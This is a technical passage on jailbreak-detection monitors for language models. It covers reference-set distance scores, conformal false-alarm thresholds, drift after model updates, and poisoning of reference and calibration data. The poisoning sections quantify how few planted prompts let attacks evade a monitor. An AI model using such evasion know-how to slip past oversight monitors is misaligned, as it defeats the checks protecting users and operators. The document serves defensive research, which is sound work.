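Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested how the size of a reference bank affects a score based on ranks. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) uses 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, but no jailbreaks. It works as follows:

1. At each layer of the model, sort all 1,600 stored prompts by their distance from the new prompt.
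2. Find the ten nearest harmless prompts and average their positions in this list.
3. Collect the averages for all layers into one sequence.
4. Score the sequence with an isolation forest fitted to the sequences of harmless prompts. An isolation forest repeatedly splits data at random values and treats points that become separated after few splits as anomalies.

If the ten nearest stored prompts are all harmless, their average position is 5.5. If harmful and harmless prompts alternate, starting with a harmful one, the ten nearest harmless prompts have an average position of 11. Zhang and colleagues expect ordinary prompts to stay near harmless examples throughout the model, while jailbreaks move between harmful and harmless neighbourhoods from layer to layer. Like kNNGuard's vote, the positions depend only on relative distances, so they don't reflect how unfamiliar a prompt is overall.

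MTK had an average AUROC of 0.940 against ten kinds of jailbreak on Llama 2 7B. Against GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, it caught 93% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

The researchers varied the bank's size on Llama 2 7B, keeping the numbers of harmless and harmful prompts equal. AutoDAN and DrAttack are other automated jailbreak methods.

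| Stored prompts of each kind | AutoDAN | DrAttack | GCG | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.912 | 0.830 | 0.771 | 0.838 |
| 800 | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.929 | 0.938 |
| 1,200 | 0.890 | 0.936 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| 1,600 | 0.909 | 0.922 | 0.887 | 0.906 |

Zhang and colleagues describe enlarging the bank beyond 800 as a marginal gain, but the AUROC fell for all three attacks. If the number of neighbours stayed at ten, the score depended on a smaller share of the bank as it grew, which may explain the decline. Chance could also account for part of it, because the results don't show how much the AUROC varies between random banks of the same size.

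The source of the prompts mattered about as much as their number. With harmful prompts from SafeRLHF, the AUROC was 0.929 when the harmless prompts came from Dolly and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat, a collection of longer conversations. The average AUROC across nine combinations of one harmless and one harmful source was 0.880, against 0.938 for the standard bank, which mixes several sources. These results fit the researchers' view that variety matters more than size, although the experiment did not vary the two independently.

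The standard bank includes 100 requests from AdvBench, which they also used to generate the attacks, so their statement that the bank and the test prompts came from different datasets is not quite true. The overlap probably didn't inflate the results much, since when the harmless half of the bank came from Alpaca or Dolly, banks with only AdvBench requests as their harmful half did worse than those with SafeRLHF.

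### Keeping a smaller subset

A service with a large log may want to store only part of it. The simplest method is random sampling, which worked well for Sun and colleagues on ImageNet. Another is to group similar vectors into clusters and store only the cluster centres. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) tested this on the small images of CIFAR-10. The full set had an AUROC of 0.925, ten centres had 0.916 and a single centre had 0.919. One centre did almost as well as the full set, probably because the normal images form one compact group. A chatbot's traffic is unlikely to form a single compact group.

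Random sampling and clustering can both lose rare topics. If 20 of the tax service's 5,000 questions are about inheritance, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about two times in three. Clustering can merge the inheritance questions into a larger topic. The operator could instead repeatedly add the prompt farthest from those already chosen. This covers rare topics early, but also picks the strangest prompts in the log first, including any attacks. Sampling a fixed number of questions from each known topic avoids both problems, provided the service has topic labels.

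### Wide coverage and sensitivity

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of training detectors to accept more prompts. They added harmless but alarming-sounding prompts to the training data of seven other jailbreak detectors. In a typical one, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. False alarms on such prompts fell for all seven detectors, but recall on GCG attacks fell for six.

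| Detector | False alarms before | False alarms after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaP | 3% | 1% | 73% | 41% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 2% | 95% | 81% |
| HiddenDetect | 6% | 4% | 83% | 80% |
| SelfDefend | 55% | 26% | 99% | 99% |

SaP lost 32 points of recall while reducing false alarms by two points, whereas SelfDefend halved its false alarms with no measured loss of recall. SelfDefend uses a separate language model to judge each prompt, which may distinguish intent better than SaP's hidden-state features. Broader coverage therefore sacrifices little recall when the score already separates the new normal prompts from attacks, but much more when it doesn't.

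MTK had a false-alarm rate of 2% on alarming but harmless prompts, with a recall of 95%. A quarter of the harmless prompts in its bank were of this kind and came from the same benchmark as the test prompts. The researchers don't report how it performs without them.

The same trade-off applies to languages and file formats. Feng and colleagues removed most false alarms on Swahili with 20 examples, but an operator first has to know that customers write in Swahili. MTK had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.95 against requests translated into Zulu, but the researchers don't describe any harmless Zulu prompts for comparison. T3's multilingual test has the same limitation.

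### A reference set for each prompt

*NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a small reference set for each new prompt. It creates three safe variants on the same topic, such as an analysis of the risks, an explanation of a refusal and a request for lawful alternatives. It then runs the prompt and the variants through the model and compares their hidden states at the last token. For the bitcoin question, every variant would also mention bitcoin, so the unusual topic should contribute less to the difference.

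The comparison uses a safety direction, which is the average difference between the hidden states of safe and harmful prompts. The system measures how much the prompt differs from its variants along this direction, how much its angle to the direction differs from theirs, and how widely all four vectors are spread. It then uses a one-class SVM and fixed rules, some based on keywords, to classify the prompt as normal or anomalous. If the prompt is anomalous, the system changes the model's hidden state to steer the model towards a refusal or a safe answer.

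The variants are only loosely tailored to each prompt. Lin and colleagues prepared them in advance for 1,725 topics taken from known jailbreaks, and only 18% of the test prompts matched a stored entry. For the rest, the system cuts the prompt to its first 220 characters, looks for words such as "malware" or "bomb", and fills in one of two sets of templates. The real request in a long prompt may come after that point.

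On Llama 3 8B, NeuroArmor reduced the share of jailbreaks that got past the model's refusals from 41.6% to 1.6%. The share of harmless but mostly sensitive prompts that the model refused fell from 30.3% to 22.1%. Without the variants, 30.3% of jailbreaks got through and the model refused 34.3% of the harmless prompts, so the local reference set appears to contribute a great deal. However, these figures measure the whole system, including the steering, rather than the detector's own recall or false-alarm rate.

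The number of variants mattered up to three:

| Safe variants per prompt | Jailbreaks not refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 36.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 22.1% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 22.2% |

The low refusal rate for harmless prompts may be fragile, since removing any one of three steering steps raised it to about 35%, above the rate for the unprotected model. Processing the extra text and applying the defence increased total running time by about 20%.

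### Vetting and splitting the data

Deciding which logged prompts count as normal is a policy decision as well as a cleaning task. Questions about hiding income may be common in the tax service's log, and leaving them in would make similar questions look normal. A guard model can do a first pass with little effort, but any harmful prompts it misses will stay in the reference set. The monitor would then be least likely to flag the kinds of harm the guard model misses.

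Human reviewers can check the result by sampling. If they read 300 randomly chosen prompts and find nothing harmful, the operator can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the set is harmful. A set of 5,000 could still contain nearly 50 harmful prompts.

The operator also has to divide the vetted prompts between the reference set and the calibration set. If a prompt is in both, its nearest neighbour is itself, at a distance of zero, which lowers its r_k. Excluding that match removes the most obvious bias, but the scores may still be too low if the operator used the same prompts to choose k, the layer or the encoder. As described, MTK has this weakness because it sets the threshold from the harmless prompts used to fit the isolation forest. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead set the threshold from a fifth of a separate validation set.

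A random split isn't enough when the log contains groups of related prompts. In Ronchetti's answer-checking data, several questions often shared a passage, so he kept every passage used in a bank out of the test set. For content moderation, he removed test prompts that shared their first 200 characters with a stored one. The tax service could similarly keep each customer's questions together, in either the reference set or the calibration set. Otherwise, a customer's calibration questions may be unusually close to that customer's stored ones, and the threshold will then be too low for new customers.

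## Keeping the monitor valid as traffic and models change

A conformal threshold's false-alarm guarantee holds only while new normal prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts. Drift can break this assumption in three ways, and each needs a different response.

| What changes | Example at the tax service | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of familiar uses | Portuguese questions rise from 5% to 20% of traffic | Reweight the calibration scores |
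| The kinds of normal use | Customers start pasting in spreadsheets | Add new examples |
| The model that produces the vectors | The service replaces Qwen3.5-4B with a newer version | Recompute the stored vectors and reset the threshold |

Reweighting helps when the calibration set has examples of every kind of normal prompt but in outdated proportions. It can't make up for a kind of prompt that is missing from the set, such as prompts containing spreadsheets. A model update changes the hidden states that prompts produce, so the distance between a hidden state from the new model and one from the old model no longer shows how similar two prompts are. A monitor that uses a separate encoder avoids this problem until the operator replaces the encoder.

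### How far the false-alarm rate can move

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A score exceeding the threshold is an event, so the false-alarm rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions for normal inputs.

Suppose 5% of normal traffic switches to a language that the monitor flags 98.4% of the time, the rate that Feng and colleagues measured for harmless Swahili. The rest keeps its rate of 1%, so the overall rate becomes

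0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 98.4% ≈ 5.9%.

Replacing 5% of the traffic can change the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, so the false-alarm rate could not have exceeded 6%. In a million prompts, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to almost 59,000.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If every normal score fell slightly, the distance could be large even though false alarms became rarer. Counting false alarms on fresh normal prompts is more informative. Out of 1,000 such prompts, about 10 should exceed a 1% threshold, with a standard deviation of about 3, whereas about 59 would in the example above.

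### Reweighting the calibration set

Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for a changed mix by giving each calibration example a weight w(xᵢ). The weight is the likelihood ratio, or how common such an input is now divided by how common it was when the operator collected the calibration set. For a monitor, the p-value becomes

p = (Σ w(xᵢ) [Sᵢ ≥ s] + w(x)) / (Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x)),

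where the bracket is again 1 if Sᵢ is at least s and 0 otherwise. If Portuguese rises from 5% to 20% of normal traffic, each Portuguese calibration question gets a weight of 20/5 = 4 and each English one a weight of 80/95 ≈ 0.84.

Reweighting makes the calibration set less informative. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this as a reduction in effective sample size, which is commonly approximated as (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². With 50 Portuguese questions among 999, the effective size is about 680. If there were only five, each would need a weight of about 40, and the effective size would fall to about 116. A new Portuguese prompt would then carry almost 4% of the total weight, so its p-value could never fall to 1%. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the equivalent condition for thresholds, which become infinite when the calibration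 examples hold too little of the total weight.

The guarantee is exact only if the weights are the true ratios, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that it holds approximately when they are close. The tax service could estimate the ratios by counting the prompts in each language, provided that the Portuguese questions themselves haven't changed. If the groups weren't known, it could train a classifier to tell old prompts from recent ones and use the classifier's odds as weights. But in 2,560 dimensions, the classifier might separate the two sets almost perfectly, which would give a few examples nearly all the weight. Recent traffic also contains attacks, but the ratios should describe only normal prompts.

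Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to predict which known group each input belongs to, so they don't need to estimate the new mix in advance. Applied to a monitor, their rule amounts to averaging the input's p-values for each group, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. If a prompt is 80% likely to belong to a group where its p-value is 3% and 20% likely to belong to one where it is 0.2%, the combined p-value is about 2.4%.

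Wang and colleagues prove their guarantee for a classifier that gives the true probabilities and for one that is multicalibrated. A multicalibrated classifier's probabilities are correct on average in every possible traffic mix, even among inputs that receive the same prediction. A third version of the guarantee averages the predictions over a batch and needs only the overall average to be correct in each mix. All three versions assume that the new traffic is a mixture of known groups. A classifier trained on English and Portuguese would have to assign a Swahili prompt to one of those two languages.

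When the operator can't describe the change, fixed weights can favour recent data. Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, bound the damage for weights chosen in advance. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the bound for a monitor is

false-alarm rate ≤ α + Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ, with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σ wⱼ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole data sequence and that of the same sequence with calibration example i and the new prompt swapped. If the prompts are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new prompt.

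Suppose the distribution of normal scores moves by one percentage point for every 1,000 questions. With 10,000 equally weighted calibration questions, the average age is 5,000 questions, and the bound allows up to 10 points of extra false alarms. If each question instead has 0.999 times the weight of the next newer one, the average age is about 1,000 questions, and the bound falls to 2 points. The p-value then cannot fall below 0.1%, however long the log is, which is the same limit as with 999 equally weighted questions.

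The bound is still loose compared with a 1% target, and an operator rarely knows the distances dᵢ. But if there is no drift, every dᵢ is zero, so the weights don't weaken the validity guarantee.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

Another approach is to correct the threshold after each mistake. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès propose an update that works without any model of the drift. For a monitor, it would be

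α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target rate, α_t is the level applied to the t-th normal prompt, γ is a step size, and err_t is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1% and γ = 0.005, a false alarm lowers α_t by 0.495 percentage points, and each normal prompt that passes raises it by 0.005.

Adding up the updates over T normal prompts gives

average false-alarm rate = α + (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

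The level α_t can't fall below −γ, because the monitor flags nothing once α_t is zero or negative. If α₁ is also 1%, the average rate over T normal prompts can therefore exceed the target by at most 3/T. Over 1,000 normal prompts, the average rate is at most 1.3%, regardless of drift.

This guarantee applies only to the average. Two false alarms in a row would lower α_t from 1% to 0.01%, below the smallest p-value possible with 999 calibration questions. The monitor would then flag nothing until 18 more normal prompts had passed. A smaller step size makes such gaps less likely but slows the response to drift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a variant that runs several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have worked well.

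All these updates depend on whether the last decision was correct. The operator can assume that unflagged prompts are normal, since few are harmful, but someone has to read the flagged ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that means reading about 10,000 flags per million prompts. Counting every flag as a false alarm would avoid this work, but then the rule would control the total flag rate instead of the false-alarm rate, and a burst of attacks would make the monitor less sensitive.

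Feedback on missed attacks is much scarcer. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) adjusts a threshold to limit the share of anomalies that pass as normal, which it calls the false positive rate. People label every flagged input and a random sample of the rest. If the sample is 1% of the rest, each anomaly found in it counts 100 times, which keeps the estimate of the rate unbiased.

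In the earlier example of a million prompts with 100 harmful ones, the monitor missed 50. Reviewers who read a random 1% of the unflagged prompts would read about 9,900 and find, on average, 0.5 harmful ones. The start-up phase is even less practical, because people must label every input until the system finds a safe threshold. The proven upper limit on the length of this phase includes the term ln(4/δ)/π², where π is the share of anomalies and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. With δ = 5%, this term is about 110 inputs when 20% are anomalies, but more than 400 million when one in 10,000 is.

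The guarantee also assumes that the distributions don't change. Vishwakarma and colleagues handle drift by using only recent labels, which shortens the period of excess misses but doesn't prevent it. *ASAT* (2025) describes a related method that updates the score as well as the threshold, and suggests detecting changes and restarting.

### Testing whether the assumption still holds

A conformal test martingale can detect a change without labels. Vovk and colleagues introduced the idea in 2003, and Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the general problem as testing exchangeability online. The test computes each new prompt's p-value against all earlier prompts, breaking ties at random. While the prompts are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

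The test bets against that pattern. It starts with a capital of 1, multiplies it by 5 whenever a p-value is 1% or less, and multiplies it by 0.9596 otherwise. The bet is fair without drift, because

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1.

The chance that the capital reaches 1,000 is then at most one in 1,000, however long the test runs. If drift raised the share of p-values below 0.01 to 5.9%, as in the language example, the capital would reach 1,000 after about 125 prompts. It might take a little longer in practice, because each unfamiliar prompt that joins the comparison set makes the next one look less unusual. A slow drift can escape detection for the same reason.

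An alarm doesn't identify its cause, which could be a wave of attacks or the rush of questions before a filing deadline. The test also can't detect changes that don't affect the scores, such as new attacks that resemble ordinary questions.

### Frozen sets, sliding windows and reviewed additions

The simplest option is to keep a frozen, carefully vetted set, which retains rare and seasonal questions but can't cover new kinds of use. A sliding window replaces the oldest prompts with recent ones. If the tax service receives 200 normal questions a day, a window of 999 calibration questions covers about five days, and one of 9,999 covers about 50. The shorter window adapts faster but makes the false-alarm rate less certain. Both would drop last April's deadline questions long before the next April.

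A window should not contain only prompts that the monitor passed. Suppose the operator resets a 1% threshold every week using the past week's unflagged prompts. The first threshold passes 99% of normal prompts, and the next passes 99% of those, or about 98% of all normal prompts. After ten resets, the monitor flags about 10.5% of normal traffic, even without drift. A random sample taken before flagging avoids this problem but may include attacks.

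The third option is to add flagged prompts to the reference set after a person has judged them harmless. This is the most direct way to cover spreadsheets or a new language, because the flags show where coverage is missing. These prompts should not also go in the calibration set. Adding 50 of them to 999 calibration questions would put about 60 scores at or above the old threshold instead of 10. A new 1% threshold would then flag only about 0.17% of normal traffic, and recall would fall. The operator also has to rescore the calibration questions after each addition to the reference set, because the new examples may lower their distances.

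The best comparison of update rules used a trained classifier. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the earliest data, then either froze it or retrained it weekly on all data so far. The new labels came from people or from the previous week's detector. The table gives recall.

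| Update rule | One month of initial labels, 0.1% false alarms | One week of initial labels, 0.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Weekly, the detector's own labels | 99.7% | 97.3% |

The frozen detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining on human labels when it started with a month of labelled data. When it started with one week of data and was retrained only monthly, it did no better than the frozen version. It also caught only 14% of successful GCG attacks and 10% of successful AutoDAN attacks, neither of which appeared in its training data.

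Piet and colleagues attribute the success of self-labelling to the slow evolution of jailbreaks, and assume that attackers don't try to evade the detector. A reference-set monitor doesn't learn from jailbreaks, so changes in normal traffic affect it more. Its equivalent of self-labelling would be to add every prompt it passes to the reference set, but this would leave out the unfamiliar normal prompts that it flags.

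### After a model update

Researchers have measured how model updates affect trained probes, but direct tests of distance-based monitors are lacking. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. They then replaced the underlying model without changing the probe or threshold. The table shows five of their 18 main tests.

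| Update | False-alarm rate, new ÷ old | Recall, old and new | AUROC, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat version | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat version | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, chat versions | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5, chat versions | 1.03 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
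| Mistral 7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first test, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio is an average over 1,000 random splits, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two figures.) Across the 18 tests, the rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, because the updates shifted harmful and harmless scores together. An operator who checked only AUROC would have missed both the rise in false alarms and the loss of half the recall.

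The largest changes came mostly from replacing a base model with its chat version, which is a bigger step than most routine updates. Shire and Kim also used a different input format in those tests, so the cause is unclear.

A frozen distance score would probably do worse than a frozen probe. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 100 steps on Alpaca's general instructions. At layer 12, this moved the average harmless hidden state by 17.5 standard deviations in total, or about 0.27 per coordinate across 4,096 coordinates. This shift was nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction, and the probe's average false-alarm rate was at most 1.44 times its target at any layer.

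The Mahalanobis distance would still increase. If the coordinates were independent and Gaussian, the shift would add 17.5², or about 306, to a squared distance that normally has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of 91. A frozen 1% threshold would then flag about 80% of normal prompts. Real coordinates are correlated, so these figures are only a rough guide.

However, a distance score is easier to repair. The operator can run the stored prompts through the new model, refit the score and reset the threshold without new labels. This requires the original text, so an operator who kept only the vectors, or only a mean and covariance, would have to collect new prompts. The recomputation is quick, as it was for kNNGuard's bank.

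Shire and Kim tested the last step, resetting the threshold, with 1,000 stored harmless prompts. The reset brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine tests where they tried it, but it doesn't necessarily restore recall. After the first update in the table, recall at the reset threshold was 35.1%, compared with 39.6% for the original model. An operator therefore also needs some labelled harmful prompts to check detection after an update.

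Smaller updates can also make a monitor less accurate. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on two models in 2,520 combinations of update, task, layer and training run. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA and related methods did so in 43% to 54%. These losses are much larger than those in Shire and Kim's fine-tuning tests, which used a different model and data. The reason for the difference is unknown.

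In a smaller set of tests, Duan learned a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, using unlabelled prompts processed by both models. This repaired all 111 damaged probes, as judged by an AUROC criterion. But Shire and Kim found that such maps often left the false-alarm rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5, so an operator who uses one still has to recalibrate.

Bakker and Louizos (2026) come closest to testing a stored reference set in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They described each prompt by its angles to a fixed set of stored examples and trained a probe on those angles. After the model was fine-tuned, they compared keeping the old vectors for the stored examples with recomputing them.

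Recomputing gave mixed results. In one test, with single-layer vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the AUROC loss from 13.0 points to 6.7. In another, with vectors that combined six layers of Qwen2.5-3B, it increased the loss from 3.6 points to 6.5. The probes kept the weights they had learned from the old angles, and those weights may not suit the recomputed angles. A plain distance score has no such weights, so these results are not strong evidence against recomputing its reference vectors.

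Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a more severe failure, in which a toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to about 0.50 after a drift of roughly one degree. They simulated the drift instead of updating a model, and the angle they report seems too small. By their formula, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates would rotate a unit vector by about 31 degrees.

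## Contaminated and poisoned reference sets

A service that builds its monitor from past traffic will probably store some attacks by accident, and a sender who knows this could plant prompts deliberately. An attack in the reference set makes similar attacks look normal, while one in the calibration set can move the threshold, which applies to every prompt.

### Stray outliers in the calibration set

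Suppose five of the tax service's 999 calibration questions are unnoticed attacks, and all five score higher than any normal question. At a 1% target, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Because the attacks take the top five places, this is the fifth-highest score among the 994 normal questions. A new normal question exceeds it with probability 5/995, or about 0.5%. The monitor therefore raises about half as many false alarms as the operator intended, but it also misses any attack that scores between the proper threshold and the raised one.

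Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove the general result. If the calibration set contains n₀ normal inputs and n₁ outliers, then

false-alarm rate ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F₁),

where F₁ is the expected share of those outliers that score at or below the threshold. In the example F₁ is zero, and the right-hand side is 0.5%. The proof extends the ranking argument behind conformal p-values. At most α(n + 1) of the n + 1 scores, counting the new one, can lie above the threshold. Each outlier up there takes one of these places, which leaves fewer for normal inputs.

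The false-alarm rate therefore stays below α whenever F₁ is less than 1 − α, as it usually is if the detector works at all. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) lists the exceptions: adversarial contamination, outliers with low scores, and contamination of the data used to fit the score. Even then, the increase in the rate is limited if the operator fits the score separately and the extra inputs only add to the calibration set. Setting F₁ to 1 gives a ceiling of α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1). With 50 low-scoring attacks among 999 calibration questions, the rate could rise from 1% to 1.05%. Someone would have to supply half of the calibration set to double the rate.

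Loss of recall is the more serious problem. Bashari and colleagues measured it on three tabular and six image datasets, using the same contamination rate for fitting the detector and for calibration. The table shows averages over the image datasets at a 1% target. The last column gives recall relative to the untreated set.

| Treatment of the calibration set | False alarms, 1% contamination | False alarms, 3% | False alarms, 5% | Relative recall, 5% |
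|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Remove every outlier | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Delete the highest scores | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim, 50 labels | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Label 50 random inputs and keep the normal ones | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |

At 5% contamination, removing every outlier nearly doubled recall. The detector was the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from the threshold.

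Deleting the highest-scoring inputs gave the most recall but broke the guarantee, even though the researchers deleted exactly as many inputs as there were outliers. Some normal inputs also have high scores, and deleting them makes the threshold too low. The same thing happens when an operator resets the threshold using only prompts that the monitor passed.

### Repairing the set with about 50 labels

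Bashari and colleagues propose a method called Label-Trim, which works as follows:

1. Score every calibration input and sort the scores.
2. Have people label the m inputs with the highest scores, for example 50.
3. Remove only the inputs that people identify as outliers.
4. Compute conformal p-values from everything that remains.

Normal inputs with high scores stay in the set, so the threshold doesn't fall too far. The labels go to high-scoring inputs because an outlier with a low score barely affects the threshold. On a collection of space-shuttle readings with 3% contamination and a 2% target, 40 to 50 labels brought recall almost to the level of a fully cleaned set. Labelling 50 random inputs and discarding the rest cannot flag anything at a 1% target, because the smallest possible p-value is then about 2%.

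The proof covers Label-Trim when the labelling budget m is at most α(n + 1). Within that limit, the false-alarm rate can exceed α by at most 1/(n₀ + 1), provided any remaining outliers tend to score high. At a 1% target, the tax service could label only ten of its 999 calibration questions, and using 50 labels would require at least 4,999 calibration questions. On the shuttle data, false alarms stayed within the target even with larger budgets, which Bashari and colleagues attribute partly to the outliers not being adversarial.

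Label-Trim corrects the threshold but not the reference set. If an attack in the reference set gives similar attacks low anomaly scores, none of them will be among the 50 inputs that people read.

### Cleaning without labels

An operator can also delete suspicious calibration prompts according to a second score, such as a guard model's rating. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, shows when this helps. If ε is the share of outliers, and the filter keeps a share p_c of normal inputs and p_d of outliers, the share of outliers afterwards is

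ε p_d / [(1 − ε) p_c + ε p_d].

If attacks make up 5% of the reference set, filtering it with a guard model that keeps 98% of normal prompts and 20% of attacks reduces the attacks' share to 1.1%. A filter that keeps both groups at the same rate leaves the share at 5%.

Filtering can also raise the false-alarm rate on normal prompts, which Wang expresses as a covariance between surviving the filter and having a low anomaly score. The rate does not rise if the guard model deletes 2% of normal prompts regardless of their distance from the reference set, but it could rise by about two percentage points if the model deletes the 2% with the largest distances. Among normal prompts, the filter's score should therefore be as unrelated to the anomaly score as possible, and filtering by the anomaly score itself is the worst choice in this respect. Wang analyses sets of predicted labels rather than anomaly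 flags, but both depend on how often a normal score crosses a threshold. The analysis excludes contamination by someone who knows the calibration set or the filter.

A third option is to delete nothing and set a stricter threshold. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) calibrates directly on recent unlabelled traffic. Suppose the operator assumes that at most 5% of this traffic is attacks, so at least 95% is normal. If the monitor flags only 0.95% of all traffic, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.95%/0.95 = 1%, even if every flagged prompt is normal. The method also needs an allowance for sampling error, which is large at such low rates. With the confidence parameter set at 5%, the monitor would flag nothing until it had more than 20,000 recent prompts.

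Balachandran tested a version that estimates the share of outliers from the data. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the actual rate averaged 4.2%, and recall was typically about two-thirds of what an ideal threshold would achieve.

### How many planted prompts each method tolerates

Poisoning differs from accidental contamination because the sender chooses where the extra prompts fall. Under the conformal p-value formula, an input escapes a flag once ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ calibration scores are at least as high as its own. With 999 calibration prompts and a 1% target, that takes ten prompts, including any normal ones that already score that high. The planted prompts need not resemble the input they protect, and they also protect every input with a lower score. Fewer prompts are needed when the target is stricter, and at 0.1% one is enough.

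Under the nearest-neighbour score, an input passes if k stored vectors lie within the threshold distance of it, however large the reference set is. Planted vectors affect only nearby inputs, because inputs elsewhere keep their old neighbours. To guard against up to m planted vectors, an operator can use the distance to the (k + m)-th neighbour instead of the k-th. At least k of the nearest k + m vectors must be genuine, so this distance is never smaller than the k-th distance in the clean set. The monitor therefore still flags every input that the clean monitor would have flagged at the same threshold. The change causes more false alarms on rare topics, or lowers recall if the operator raises the threshold to compensate.

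*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar limit for classifiers that take a majority vote among neighbours. Each planted example can replace one vote for the winning class with one for the runner-up. If 13 neighbours vote ten to three, three planted examples can't change the result, but four can. kNNGuard also uses 13 neighbours, but it gives closer ones more weight, so this count doesn't apply to it exactly.

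*Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld, 2022) proves that placing planted examples to change as many classifications as possible is NP-hard, even with k = 1 and one planted example. This means that no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case. Each target is surrounded by a ball within which a planted example would change the target's class, and the attacker must find a point that lies in the most balls at once. With one target there is only one ball, so this difficulty does not protect against a sender who wants to change the classification of a single input.

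Vartanian and colleagues also found that approximate attacks work well in practice. As a defence, they reduced the number of dimensions. On images of handwritten digits, this made attacks up to 26% less effective and increased prediction errors by less than 1%. It could increase errors more in an anomaly monitor, because the discarded dimensions may be the ones in which an attack stands out.

### The cap on Mahalanobis distance

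The Mahalanobis score is more sensitive, because distant reference prompts increase the variance that the score divides by. Consider one dimension. Normal prompts have a mean of 0 and a variance of σ², and a share ε of the reference set sits at a distant point δ. The mean of the whole set is then εδ, and its variance is (1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)δ². The squared distance of the point δ is therefore

D² = (δ − εδ)² / [(1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)δ²] = (1 − ε)δ² / (σ² + εδ²).

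As δ grows, D² approaches (1 − ε)/ε but never exceeds it. With σ = 1 and δ = 20, D² is 400 if the reference set is clean and about 79 if 1% of the set lies at δ. With 1% of the set at δ, D² at that point cannot exceed 99, however large δ is.

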